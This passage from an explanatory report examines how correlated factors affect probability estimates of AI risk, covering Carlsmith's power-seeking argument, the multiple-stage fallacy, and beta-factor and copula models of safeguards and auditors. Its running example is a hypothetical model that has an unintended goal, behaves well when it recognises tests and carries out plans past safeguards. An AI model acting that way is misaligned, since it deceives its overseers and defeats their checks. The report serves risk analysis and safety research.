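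Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Measuring the correlation between two checkers' errors would not reveal this kind of dependence. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of problems when working alone, but 40 per cent when each knows the other will also look. If their errors are independent, together they miss 16 per cent, four times the 4 per cent an analyst would calculate from their solo records. If each missed more than about 45 per cent when paired, the two together would miss more than one reviewer working alone. The developer therefore has to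 test safeguards together, in the arrangement it will use.

### When do extra layers help?

Extra safeguards can still help. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI checker can add a lot of safety if its errors differ from a person's. People get tired and stop noticing familiar hazards, while language models fail in other ways. If a laboratory worker spots 80 per cent of hazards, an AI spots 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, only 6 per cent of hazards get past both. The paper also cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent.

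The 6 per cent figure assumes that the worker and the AI miss hazards independently, but adding the AI would still help if their misses were substantially correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, together they would miss about 11.5 per cent of hazards, little more than half of what the worker misses alone. The greater danger, as Radpour recognises, is that people come to rely on the AI uncritically. A worker who checked only what the AI flagged would miss at least 30 per cent of hazards, more than without the AI.

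*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) describes other advantages of layers, along with the objections. Different layers can guard against different threats, and even a layer that fails may delay an attack or give warning of it. Spending more and more on one layer also tends to bring diminishing returns. But each new layer takes money and attention from the others, and a complicated system is harder to check for mistakes.

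OscarD's strongest objection concerns intelligent adversaries. Unlike a flood, a capable attacker can look for gaps in the defences and may find a way past every layer below a certain strength. The attacker's skill is then a common cause of all the failures. Suppose 10 per cent of harmful attempts come from an AI skilled enough to get past any ordinary layer, and each layer independently misses 10 per cent of the others. One layer misses 19 per cent of all attempts, two miss 10.9 per cent and five miss just over 10 per cent, which is the same kind of floor that limits backup pumps. If the developer has two layers and strengthens one so that it also stops half of the skilled attempts, the two together miss 5.9 per cent, which is lower than any number of ordinary layers could achieve.

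## Is it enough to condition each step on the earlier ones?

An analyst can allow for every shared cause, including an attacker's skill, without identifying any of them. The chain rule does this by making each factor conditional on the events before it:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

The chain rule is exact however the events depend on each other, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Each later factor adds one more event in the same way. If the events are independent, the rule reduces to the product of their marginal probabilities.

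In the running example with the strong trait T behind all four prerequisites, about 2,000 of 10,000 models have an unintended goal. Of those, 1,233 also recognise tests and behave well in them, 858 of these can also carry out a long plan, and the safeguards fail to stop 600 of the 858. The four factors are about 0.20, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.70, and their product is 0.060, as before, although the calculation doesn't use T. The right factors already include the dependence, so adding an allowance for correlation would count it twice.

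The factors are hard to get right because nobody can count 10,000 models that don't exist yet. People estimate the factors by judgement instead, and much of the argument over how well they do it concerns a single report.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

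| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build and afford highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
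| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and called the figures unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

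Conditioning on earlier premises does change the numbers. An appendix to the report shortens the argument by leaving out the premise about incentives, and the probability of the alignment premise falls from 40 to 35 per cent. Taken at face value, these round figures imply that Carlsmith would give the alignment premise only about 15 per cent if incentives were weak, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. The probability is lower because a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without strong incentives.

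Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. The argument remains valid, since the catastrophe still follows if all six are true. Thorstad disputes the reasons for expecting AI to seek power on a catastrophic scale, an objection that doesn't depend on multiplying the premises' probabilities.

But the percentages no longer fit the restated premises. The fourth is now that "some such misaligned systems" will seek power, which requires that somebody has built them. If each premise can hold only when the earlier ones do, its unconditional probability is the figure in the last column of the table, so the fourth premise has a probability of 14 per cent, not 65. Multiplying the six unconditional figures would give about 0.003 per cent, roughly 2,000 times too low. The restatement also changes what it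 means to reject a premise. A reader who expects no powerful AI before 2070 should reject the unconditional fourth premise, but could still accept Carlsmith's conditional figure of 65 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the chain rule tend to get answers that are too low, an error he named the multiple-stage fallacy. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

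Arbital describes several ways to go wrong. People may mistakenly multiply marginal probabilities. Even if they try to condition, they may not move their estimates far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. Since people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, anyone can also make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

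The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. In March, traders knew how he had passed the four stages, but a forecaster in August could assume only that he had. The right conditional probability in August was therefore an average over all the ways he might have passed them. Even if that average had been 25 per cent, later estimates could have reached 75 per cent in up to a third of those cases. The example was also chosen after the surprise, and a fair test would include stage-by-stage forecasts that turned out well.

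Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report. If an estimator tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. Soares also argued that later factors should be high because, if the world has already passed one or two surprising stages, some underlying force (the shared trait, here inferred from its effects) is probably driving all of them.

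Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by also restating the argument as a list of ways humanity might be fine. Soares objected that any one item on that list would be enough for survival, so giving each a middling probability pushes the overall chance of survival up. A better check would be a list of things that must *all* go right. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. That is a fair objection to the list, but critics make the same objection to lists of conditions for catastrophe.

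The usual defence of estimating in stages is that the chain rule is a theorem, so only the inputs can be wrong. Kaufman (2016) made this defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky used one of Kaufman's posts as an example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman pointed out that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier steps. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprises, and that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to 75 per cent. But he thought that people who estimate a large, uncertain outcome in one go have little to base the estimate on, and that going through the steps helps them notice what could go wrong.

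Kaufman's evidence for the method is that businesses use it successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. But a business can measure those factors. If 100 of 1,000 visitors fill a basket and 30 of the 100 pay, the measured 30 per cent is already conditional on filling a basket. The example supports the chain rule, which nobody disputes, but it is little evidence of whether people can guess conditional probabilities accurately.

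A more recent exchange shows how hard this is to settle by argument. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI by multiplying 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and said that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that calling the figures conditional does not make them right. Someone could just as well ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, assign 99 per cent to every year because it feels reasonable, and get a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

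That example shows that careless staging can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it, but it does not show which of the blogger's figures is wrong. The natural ones to check first are the two factors of 0.3, which are the chance that ordinary training fails to align AI and the chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, which is a reason to raise the second factor. Raising it to 0.5 would make the total 4.3 per cent. But a visible failure might also make researchers try harder, which is a reason to lower it. Critics and defenders can argue about that factor directly, without deciding whether staging is a fallacy.

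### How far the later factors have to move

In the running example, an estimator starts with a marginal probability of 0.2 for each prerequisite. Suppose the estimator then conditions on the earlier steps and raises each later factor to 0.3, which feels like a large adjustment. The result, 0.2 × 0.3³ = 0.0054, is more than three times the 0.0016 under independence but only about one eleventh of the correct 0.060. None of the three later factors is too low by much more than a factor of two, but the errors multiply.

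The first discovery, that the system has an unintended goal, accounts for most of the increase in the probability of T, raising it to 0.875 on its own. Someone who adjusts only a little at every step will therefore underestimate T the most right after that discovery.

The advice to use more extreme conditional probabilities helps only if the shared cause is strong. With the weaker trait from the earlier example, the correct factors are about 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.31. The same estimator's 0.3 would then make the answer slightly too high, at 0.0054 instead of 0.0041.

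Carlsmith replied to Soares that a factor underlying several premises should become a premise itself. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he has it, and also allow for his winning without it. In the running example, the forecaster would estimate T first, at 0.25, and then four factors of 0.7. Those are much easier to judge than 0.62, because the forecaster no longer has to work out what each prerequisite reveals about a hidden trait.

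### Do people condition well?

Psychologists have tested a simple version of the task. In an experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and a second bag holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and eight are red. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is 97 per cent, but people typically answered between 70 and 80 per cent. The bag corresponds to T and the chips to prerequisites. If an estimator in the running example found an unintended goal and raised the probability of T only to 0.5, the next factor would be 0.37 instead of 0.62.

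Real forecasts lack such clean proportions, and people also make errors in the other direction. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts. So laboratory results are a reason to worry that people condition too timidly, but they can't be used to correct a forecast about AI.

Another test is to ask people directly for the overall probability and compare it with the product of the probabilities they give for each step. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports both for superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 0.2 per cent. Their median for all six together was 1 per cent, about five times as high. The survey also asked the forecasters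 whether their own product differed from their direct estimate, and named the multiple-stage fallacy.

The gap fits the fallacy, but taking medians can produce a gap even when each forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters give two steps the probabilities 0.2 and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.9 and 0.1. The median for each step is 0.2, so the product of the medians is 0.04. But the forecasters' own products are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09. To detect poor conditioning, one has to compare each forecaster's two answers.

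Of the twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's original report and gave their own probabilities, nine gave one for every premise. Eight of those nine gave an overall estimate about equal to the product of their premise probabilities. The exception was the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44 per cent but whose overall estimate was 65 per cent. Part of that gap could come from catastrophes that the six premises don't cover. The eight matches are weak evidence that those reviewers conditioned each premise properly on the earlier ones, since anyone who reports the product as their overall estimate will get a match.

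Soares instead made an estimate with each version of the argument, getting 77 per cent with three stages and 69 per cent with six. Soares took the difference as a sign of still being partly subject to the bias, even while warning others about it. The eight-point gap is small compared with the distance to Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about AI and how the world would respond to it, rather than about how many steps to use.

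### Correlated answers and correlated events

The twelve reviewers' answers on the six premises also tend to rise and fall together. A 2023 forum analysis found positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If each sign were a fair coin toss, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4 per cent of the time. The analysis used this result to illustrate the claim that people underestimate how closely the stages depend on each other.

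The same author told readers to put almost no trust in the result. The 15 correlations are based on the same few answers, so they are not independent. The author also dropped one reviewer and split Soares's combined figures evenly among several premises, which gave Soares similar high values on all of them. The author admitted that they might have left the calculation out of the post if it had come out the other way.

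A more basic problem is that correlation between people's answers does not measure dependence between events. Suppose an optimist gives each of four prerequisites a probability of 0.1 and a pessimist gives each 0.3, whatever happens to the others. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but both believe the prerequisites are independent. If the members of a panel all give 0.20, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.70, their answers do not vary, so there is no correlation to measure, yet they all believe the prerequisites are strongly dependent.

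The disagreement does matter to a third person who can't tell whether the optimist or the pessimist is right, because each prerequisite that holds is evidence for the pessimist. If that person starts from even odds, the factors should be 0.20, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.29. This is state-of-knowledge correlation, which raised the same product from 0.0016 to 0.0041 in the earlier example. Averaging the two answers at each step before multiplying would remove this correlation. Carlsmith suspected that much of the dependence among the six premises is of this kind. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious causal link to how soon powerful AI arrives, but seeing a forecaster proved right about one could make someone more inclined to trust that forecaster about the other.

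The effect appears in the real reviews. Averaging the nine complete sets of answers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2 per cent, twice as much. Two reviewers with very high totals account for most of the second figure, so it is not a good estimate of the risk. But multiplying first is the better way to give the nine reviewers equal weight, because it keeps each reviewer's answers together.

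### Drawing each step from a different forecaster

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates posted under the name Froolow, takes the opposite approach. It starts from a survey of 42 people about the steps in Carlsmith's model. Bates generated many synthetic forecasts by drawing an answer for each step separately, so one forecast could combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people could stop a dangerous AI. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to argue that we should not be surprised to see no alien civilisations.

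The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI varied widely across the synthetic forecasts. It was below 1 per cent in about a third of them, below 3 per cent in more than half, and above 35 per cent in 7.6 per cent of them. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 per cent. Bates argues that low-risk worlds are more common than people's average estimates suggest, because a single low factor is enough to make the whole product low.

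Critics objected that separate draws treat the answers as independent. If a forecaster is wrong about the first step, we should trust them less on the others too. Bates accepted this as the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, but knew of no strong theoretical reason to think that particular steps were closely correlated. Carlsmith had tried a similar rough simulation and noted in the 2021 report that it narrowed the range of results but missed some correlations.

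If the optimist and the pessimist each keep their own answers, the four-part scenario has a probability of either 0.0001 or 0.0081, with equal odds. Drawing each answer separately from one of the two at random gives each extreme a 1 in 16 chance and puts most forecasts in between. The average falls from 0.0041 to 0.0016. Keeping each person's answers together therefore makes both very dangerous and very safe worlds more common. The objection is compatible with Bates's claim that we may well live in a low-risk world, but it undermines the estimate of how much danger the other worlds add.

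The headline figure does not show this problem because it is a geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of a product is the same however its factors are correlated, and using odds changes little when the probabilities are small. For the optimist and pessimist, the geometric mean is about 0.0009 whether or not their answers are kept together. It is also the wrong number for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9 per cent. In Bates's simulation, the ordinary average was 9.65 per cent, six times the headline figure.

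Bates also found that respondents' direct estimates of the total roughly matched the products of their steps. That counts a little against the idea that staging always produces much lower numbers, although respondents could see all the steps while estimating the total.

### Ready-made factors from human reliability

Engineers who study human error have long needed conditional probabilities that nobody could measure. If a technician forgets to reopen one valve after maintenance, the chance of forgetting the next one is higher, but few plants have records of such pairs. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC set out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which gives analysts five levels of dependence to choose from. N is the probability of the second error considered alone, and each level has a formula for its probability once the first error has happened.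 The last two columns apply the formulas to the running example, using the same level at every step after the first:

| Dependence | Formula | Factor when N = 0.2 | All four prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 0.0016 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.0028 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.0062 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.043 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Each formula raises the probability from N by a fixed fraction of the gap between N and 1, which is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. When the two events have the same marginal probability, this fraction equals their correlation. The strong trait produces a correlation of 0.52 between any two prerequisites, close to high dependence, and the weak trait produces 0.047, close to low dependence.

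The levels help prevent analysts from adjusting too little, especially when the events are rare. If the technician forgets each valve with probability 0.01, someone guessing might only double the probability of forgetting the second after the first, to 0.02. Under low dependence it becomes about 0.06, and under high dependence about 0.5. An analyst chooses the level by asking how close the two tasks are in time and place, how closely they are related, and whether the same person does both under stress. For AI prerequisites, the equivalent questions would be whether they draw on the same skill, goal or training.

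Swain and Guttmann set the fractions by judgement, and moving from moderate to high dependence makes the four-part scenario seven times as likely, so two analysts who differ by one level can reach very different conclusions. The method normally conditions each step only on the previous one, which keeps the factor constant. With a shared trait, the factor keeps rising as evidence for the trait builds up, so the strong trait gives 0.060 while high dependence gives 0.043. None of the five levels covers negative dependence. If developers watch their most capable models more closely, the factor for the safeguards should be below 0.2, but every level above zero would raise it.

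## How should a shared cause be put into an AI threat model?

Published AI risk models mostly leave out shared causes. In a September 2026 report that draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent. They think this is rarely justified, because abilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

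Analysts have a practical reason to assume independence, since estimates for the 45 pairs among ten parameters may be too uncertain to be worth adding. Even all 45 would not fully describe the dependence, because events can be independent in pairs and still be dependent as a group. A complete description of ten yes-or-no events takes 1,023 probabilities, so every usable method replaces most of them with an assumption about where the dependence comes from. For instance, if a single yes-or-no trait accounts for all the dependence among the ten events, 21 numbers are enough, one for the trait and two for each event.

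### How SaferAI's cyber models handle dependence

In December 2025 researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Experts then estimate

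P(step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and given the AI's benchmark score).

The benchmark score stands for the hardest hacking task the AI can solve. For one model of a ransomware attack, nine security experts each gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

The chain rule requires each factor to be conditional on all the earlier steps, not only the last one. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the last one is enough, because the whole attack fails if any step fails. But the four-part scenario also fails if any prerequisite fails, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer there. With the strong trait T behind all four prerequisites, any one of them has probability 0.617 once another is known to hold. Conditioning only on the previous prerequisite gives 0.2 × 0.617³ ≈ 0.047 instead of the correct 0.060. With ten prerequisites,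 the shortcut gives 0.0026 instead of 0.0071, because it leaves out the evidence for T that builds up as more prerequisites hold.

The shortcut is exact if each step can succeed only when the one before it did. For example, hackers cannot move through a network they have not entered, so "they moved through the network" implies that they got in. Many attack steps are nested like this, and even when they aren't, an expert may read "the previous step succeeded" as "the attack has got this far". But Murray and colleagues write that their steps need not follow the order of the attack, so those steps may not be nested. The four prerequisites are not nested, since a model can carry out a long plan without recognising tests.

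Conditioning each step on the benchmark score helps, because the score is evidence about T, a cause that many steps share. Suppose 90 per cent of models with T score high, as do 10 per cent of models without it. Among high scorers, all four prerequisites hold with probability 0.180. Conditioning on the score alone gives 0.081, and conditioning on the previous step as well gives 0.175. Among low scorers, the correct probability is 0.0086, but conditioning on both the score and the previous step gives only 0.0020. A low score makes T unlikely at the start, so several prerequisites must hold before T becomes likely, and this method uses only the latest one. The method is therefore least accurate for models that look safe on the benchmark.

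Murray and colleagues also keep each expert's answers together when they simulate the total damage. They pick one expert at random and take every value from that person before picking again, whereas Bates's simulation mixed answers from different experts.

It does not cover a single expert's doubts about several steps at once. Experts also give a range for each value, but the simulation draws from each range separately, so an expert who suspects that all of their estimates are too low has no way to express that.

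A bias shared by the experts is also a problem. For the full set of nine models, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, all played by one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware model, where they could compare these with human experts, the simulated experts disagreed less and predicted a much smaller increase in risk. The lower disagreement may be real consensus, but the simulated experts are also a clear example of a common-cause group, because one model produced all their estimates.

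### What the published models leave out

SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, lists some dependencies that the cyber models omit. One links the number of attackers to their chance of success. More people are likely to try an attack that usually works, so the two should rise together. Suppose it is equally likely that there are 100 attackers with a 1 per cent chance each or 300 with a 3 per cent chance each. Multiplying the averages, 200 attackers and 2 per cent, gives 4 expected successes, but the correct figure is 5, the average of 1 and 9.

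The cyber models also don't include the attacker's skill as a separate cause, although the companion paper gives it as an example of a cause that affects several steps. Where an attacker can use any of several techniques, the formula treats them as independent. If they share a cause, the error is in the other direction, and the formula overestimates the probability of the attack.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar product of probabilities in their work on cyber thresholds. They define each phase's probability as conditional on all the earlier phases, as the chain rule requires. But they say that they do not adjust these probabilities for the attacker's skill and that they neglect correlation between stages. A truly conditional probability would already include that correlation.

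Suppose a fifth of attackers are skilled and pass each of three phases with probability 0.8, while the rest pass each with probability 0.2. The average probability of passing a phase is 0.32 among all attackers who start, and cubing that gives 0.033 for passing all three. The correct probability is 0.109, more than three times as high, because skilled attackers are a fifth of those who start but half of those who pass the first phase. Multiplying the phase probabilities gives the correct answer if each is conditional on passing the earlier phases, which makes them 0.32, 0.50 and 0.68.

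### Adding the cause as a shared parent

The most direct fix is to add the shared cause, such as the attacker's skill or the trait T, to the model as a variable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable has a probability conditional on the variables that point to it. In the four-part scenario, an arrow runs from T to each prerequisite. The analyst supplies nine numbers: the probability of T, and the probability of each prerequisite with and without T. Specifying the probability of every combination of the four prerequisites directly would take 15 numbers.

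The network gives 0.060 for all four prerequisites because that figure was calculated from it. Its advantage is that analysts can change one part and recalculate the rest. If a developer halves the share of models with T, the probability of all four falls to 0.030, and each marginal probability falls from 0.2 to 0.117. If a study shows that a particular model lacks T, analysts can use the same network to update the probabilities for that model. In the network, T can also make one prerequisite more likely and another less likely.

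This approach depends on the analyst naming the right cause. The model leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of, and it misses some of the dependence between prerequisites if a cause is described too coarsely. The number of probabilities needed for a prerequisite also doubles with each yes-or-no cause added, so four causes require 16 and ten require 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that experts find such probabilities hard to estimate where there is little data.

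Ordinary Bayesian networks cannot contain loops either. If developers monitor a suspicious model more closely, and the model responds to the monitoring, the arrows would have to form a loop. An analyst can avoid this by making a separate copy of each variable for each period, but the extra copies require more estimates.

### Joining separate estimates with a copula

When analysts believe that two things are linked but can't say why, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests using a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The cyber models do not use one.

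The Gaussian copula is a common choice. In the four-part scenario, it gives every model four hidden scores, one for each prerequisite, and each score follows a bell curve. A prerequisite holds if its score is in the top 20 per cent. The analyst then sets the correlation between the scores. A correlation of zero makes the prerequisites independent, and a correlation of one makes all four hold in the same models. In both cases, each prerequisite's marginal probability stays at 0.2.

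The marks need a correlation of about 0.77 to reproduce the 0.123 probability that both prerequisites in a given pair hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.077, about 28 per cent higher than in the trait model. Both models give the same probabilities for each prerequisite and each pair, so a survey of pairs could not show which model is right.

The single and pair probabilities only restrict the probability of meeting all four prerequisites to between 0 and 0.123. The lower limit would apply if 24.7 per cent of models met exactly three prerequisites, 6 per cent met one and the rest met none. Choosing a copula means choosing a value in that range, usually for mathematical convenience.

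Copulas are better suited to quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the analyst mainly wants to represent high values occurring together. They are less useful for planning a repair, because the analyst cannot tell from a correlation of 0.77 which change to a model's training would reduce it.

### Doing without a model of dependence

The Fréchet bounds can be calculated from the marginal probabilities alone. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a care-home robot directed by a language model. One layer of safeguards checks the robot's plan against the user's wishes and the rules, another checks that the robot is in a situation it is approved for, and the last controls its movements. The robot is safe only if all three layers work. Their illustrative probabilities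 of working are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

However the layers' failures are correlated, the chance that all three work is between 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77 and 0.90. If they are independent, it is 0.787. The range is fairly narrow because each layer usually works. All three layers have to work, so a shared cause that makes them fail on the same occasions increases the chance that they all work. If the layers were backups for one another, the same shared cause would make the system less safe.

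Bensalem and colleagues also try to raise the lower bound by adding the probability that two layers fail together, which they set at 0.02 for each of the three pairs. This raises the bound from 0.77 to 0.830. But when they include a 0.004 probability that all three layers fail, the exact answer is 0.826, below the supposed lower bound. Adding the pairs counts a triple failure too many times. A triple failure could have a probability as high as 0.02, so the lower bound from these figures should be 0.81.

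Their chain-rule calculation gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. The chain rule is also exact, so this result differs from 0.826 because the two sets of invented inputs describe different robots. Calculating a probability in two ways is a quick test of whether an expert's estimates are consistent.

For the four-part scenario, the bounds run from 0 to 0.2, which is too wide to show whether the probability exceeds a threshold of 1 in 100. They would settle the question if one prerequisite were rare enough. If the safeguards missed only 1 harmful attempt in 200, for instance, the scenario's probability could not exceed 0.005, however the prerequisites depended on one another. Bounds are therefore a good first calculation, though analysts will usually need to do more.

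### Two direct uses of the beta factor

A beta factor is a simpler way to model dependence than a full network. It is a single number, the share of a component's failures that affect the whole group. In 2026 two research groups applied it to AI systems that check or back up one another.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied a system that reads official web pages and lists the hazard warnings for a chemical. Three AI models read the same page, and the system keeps each warning that a majority report. The models were not equally reliable, so the researchers based the shared failure on the best one:

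shared failure probability = β × failure probability of the best model.

A shared failure makes all three models wrong. Otherwise they fail independently, at rates that keep each model's total failure rate unchanged. The system fails if at least two models fail or the vote-counting program fails.

They did not estimate β but tried values from 0 to 1. With a perfect vote counter, this moved the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 0.061 to 0.071. A vote counter that failed 5 per cent of the time had a larger effect, raising the whole range from 0.035–0.061 to 0.083–0.108. GPT-5-mini alone had a range of 0.0005–0.036, so the vote did not clearly improve on the best model.

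The small effect of β comes partly from the formula. On chemicals with several warnings, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, while Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The most likely way for the vote to fail is for the two weaker models to outvote the best one. If they fail independently, this happens about 4 per cent of the time, but if Gemini fails only when Qwen does, it happens 10 per cent of the time. The formula cannot represent a cause that affects only those two, because it caps the shared failure rate at the best model's, which is tiny, so setting β to 1 does not give the worst case.

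The data provide little evidence about which is closer to the truth, because only seven chemicals had several warnings. Gemini and Qwen never failed together, although we would expect about three joint failures if they failed independently. But Gemini's failures all came from one of the seven chemicals and Qwen's from three, so they would fail on different chemicals four times in seven by chance. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating β in future from how the models disagree on new cases.

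Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use beta factors to grade audits of AI agents. An auditor may itself be an AI, and may run on the same model and tools as the agent it checks. Suppose each shared component has some probability g of making both of them miss a fault. The probability G that at least one component does so, the total probability p that the auditor misses a fault, and the beta factor are then

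G = 1 − (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × …

p = G + (1 − G) × q

β = G / p,

where q is the chance of a miss when no shared component is to blame. Ghanem and Al-Bander set p at 0.10 and choose a value of β for each of four grades. The last column gives the share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor would catch:

| What auditor and agent share | Beta factor | Where the value comes from | Faults caught |
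|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tools and hosting | 0.90 | Declared | 9.9% |
| Tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | 0.70 | Declared | 29.0% |
| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | A panel of nine AI judges | 50.9% |
| No learned component, and fixed programs make the main checks | 0.05 | Top of the IEC 61508 range for diverse electronics | 85.9% |

Only the third value rests on measurements of AI systems. It comes from Kohli's finding that nine language models judging sentence pairs were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44 between their errors. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, that correlation gives a 4.6 per cent chance of a shared miss, and so a beta factor of 0.46. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, but using their actual error rate and correlation gives a similar beta factor, 0.49. Judging sentence pairs may not resemble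 auditing an agent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer indicative.

The results depend heavily on the declared values. In the example, an internal audit team uses a second agent built on the same model and reports 60 per cent of what that agent finds. The audit then reveals 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. Varying β from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40 to 80 per cent gives figures between 2.0 and 15.7 per cent. Using a different model remains better than using the same one across these ranges, so the grades are more useful for ranking audits than for predicting how many faults they will find.

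### Testing the beta factor on the four-part scenario

In the four-part scenario, suppose each prerequisite has probability Q = 0.2. With probability βQ, a shared cause makes all four hold. Otherwise, each holds independently with probability q = (Q − βQ) / (1 − βQ), which keeps each prerequisite's marginal probability at 0.2. This is slightly more exact than engineers' usual formula, which works best when failures are rare.

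With β = 0.3, the shared cause has probability 0.06 and the other term adds almost nothing, so all four hold with probability 0.060, which matches the trait model. But a given pair holds with probability 0.081, a third less than the trait model's 0.123. Fitting β to the pairs instead gives a value of about 0.58, but all four then hold with probability 0.115, nearly twice the correct figure.

| Method | A given two hold | A given three hold | All four hold |
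|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| Shared trait | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| Previous prerequisite only | 0.123 | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| Gaussian copula, fitted to pairs | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| Beta factor of 0.58, fitted to pairs | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Beta factor of 0.3, fitted to all four | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.060 |

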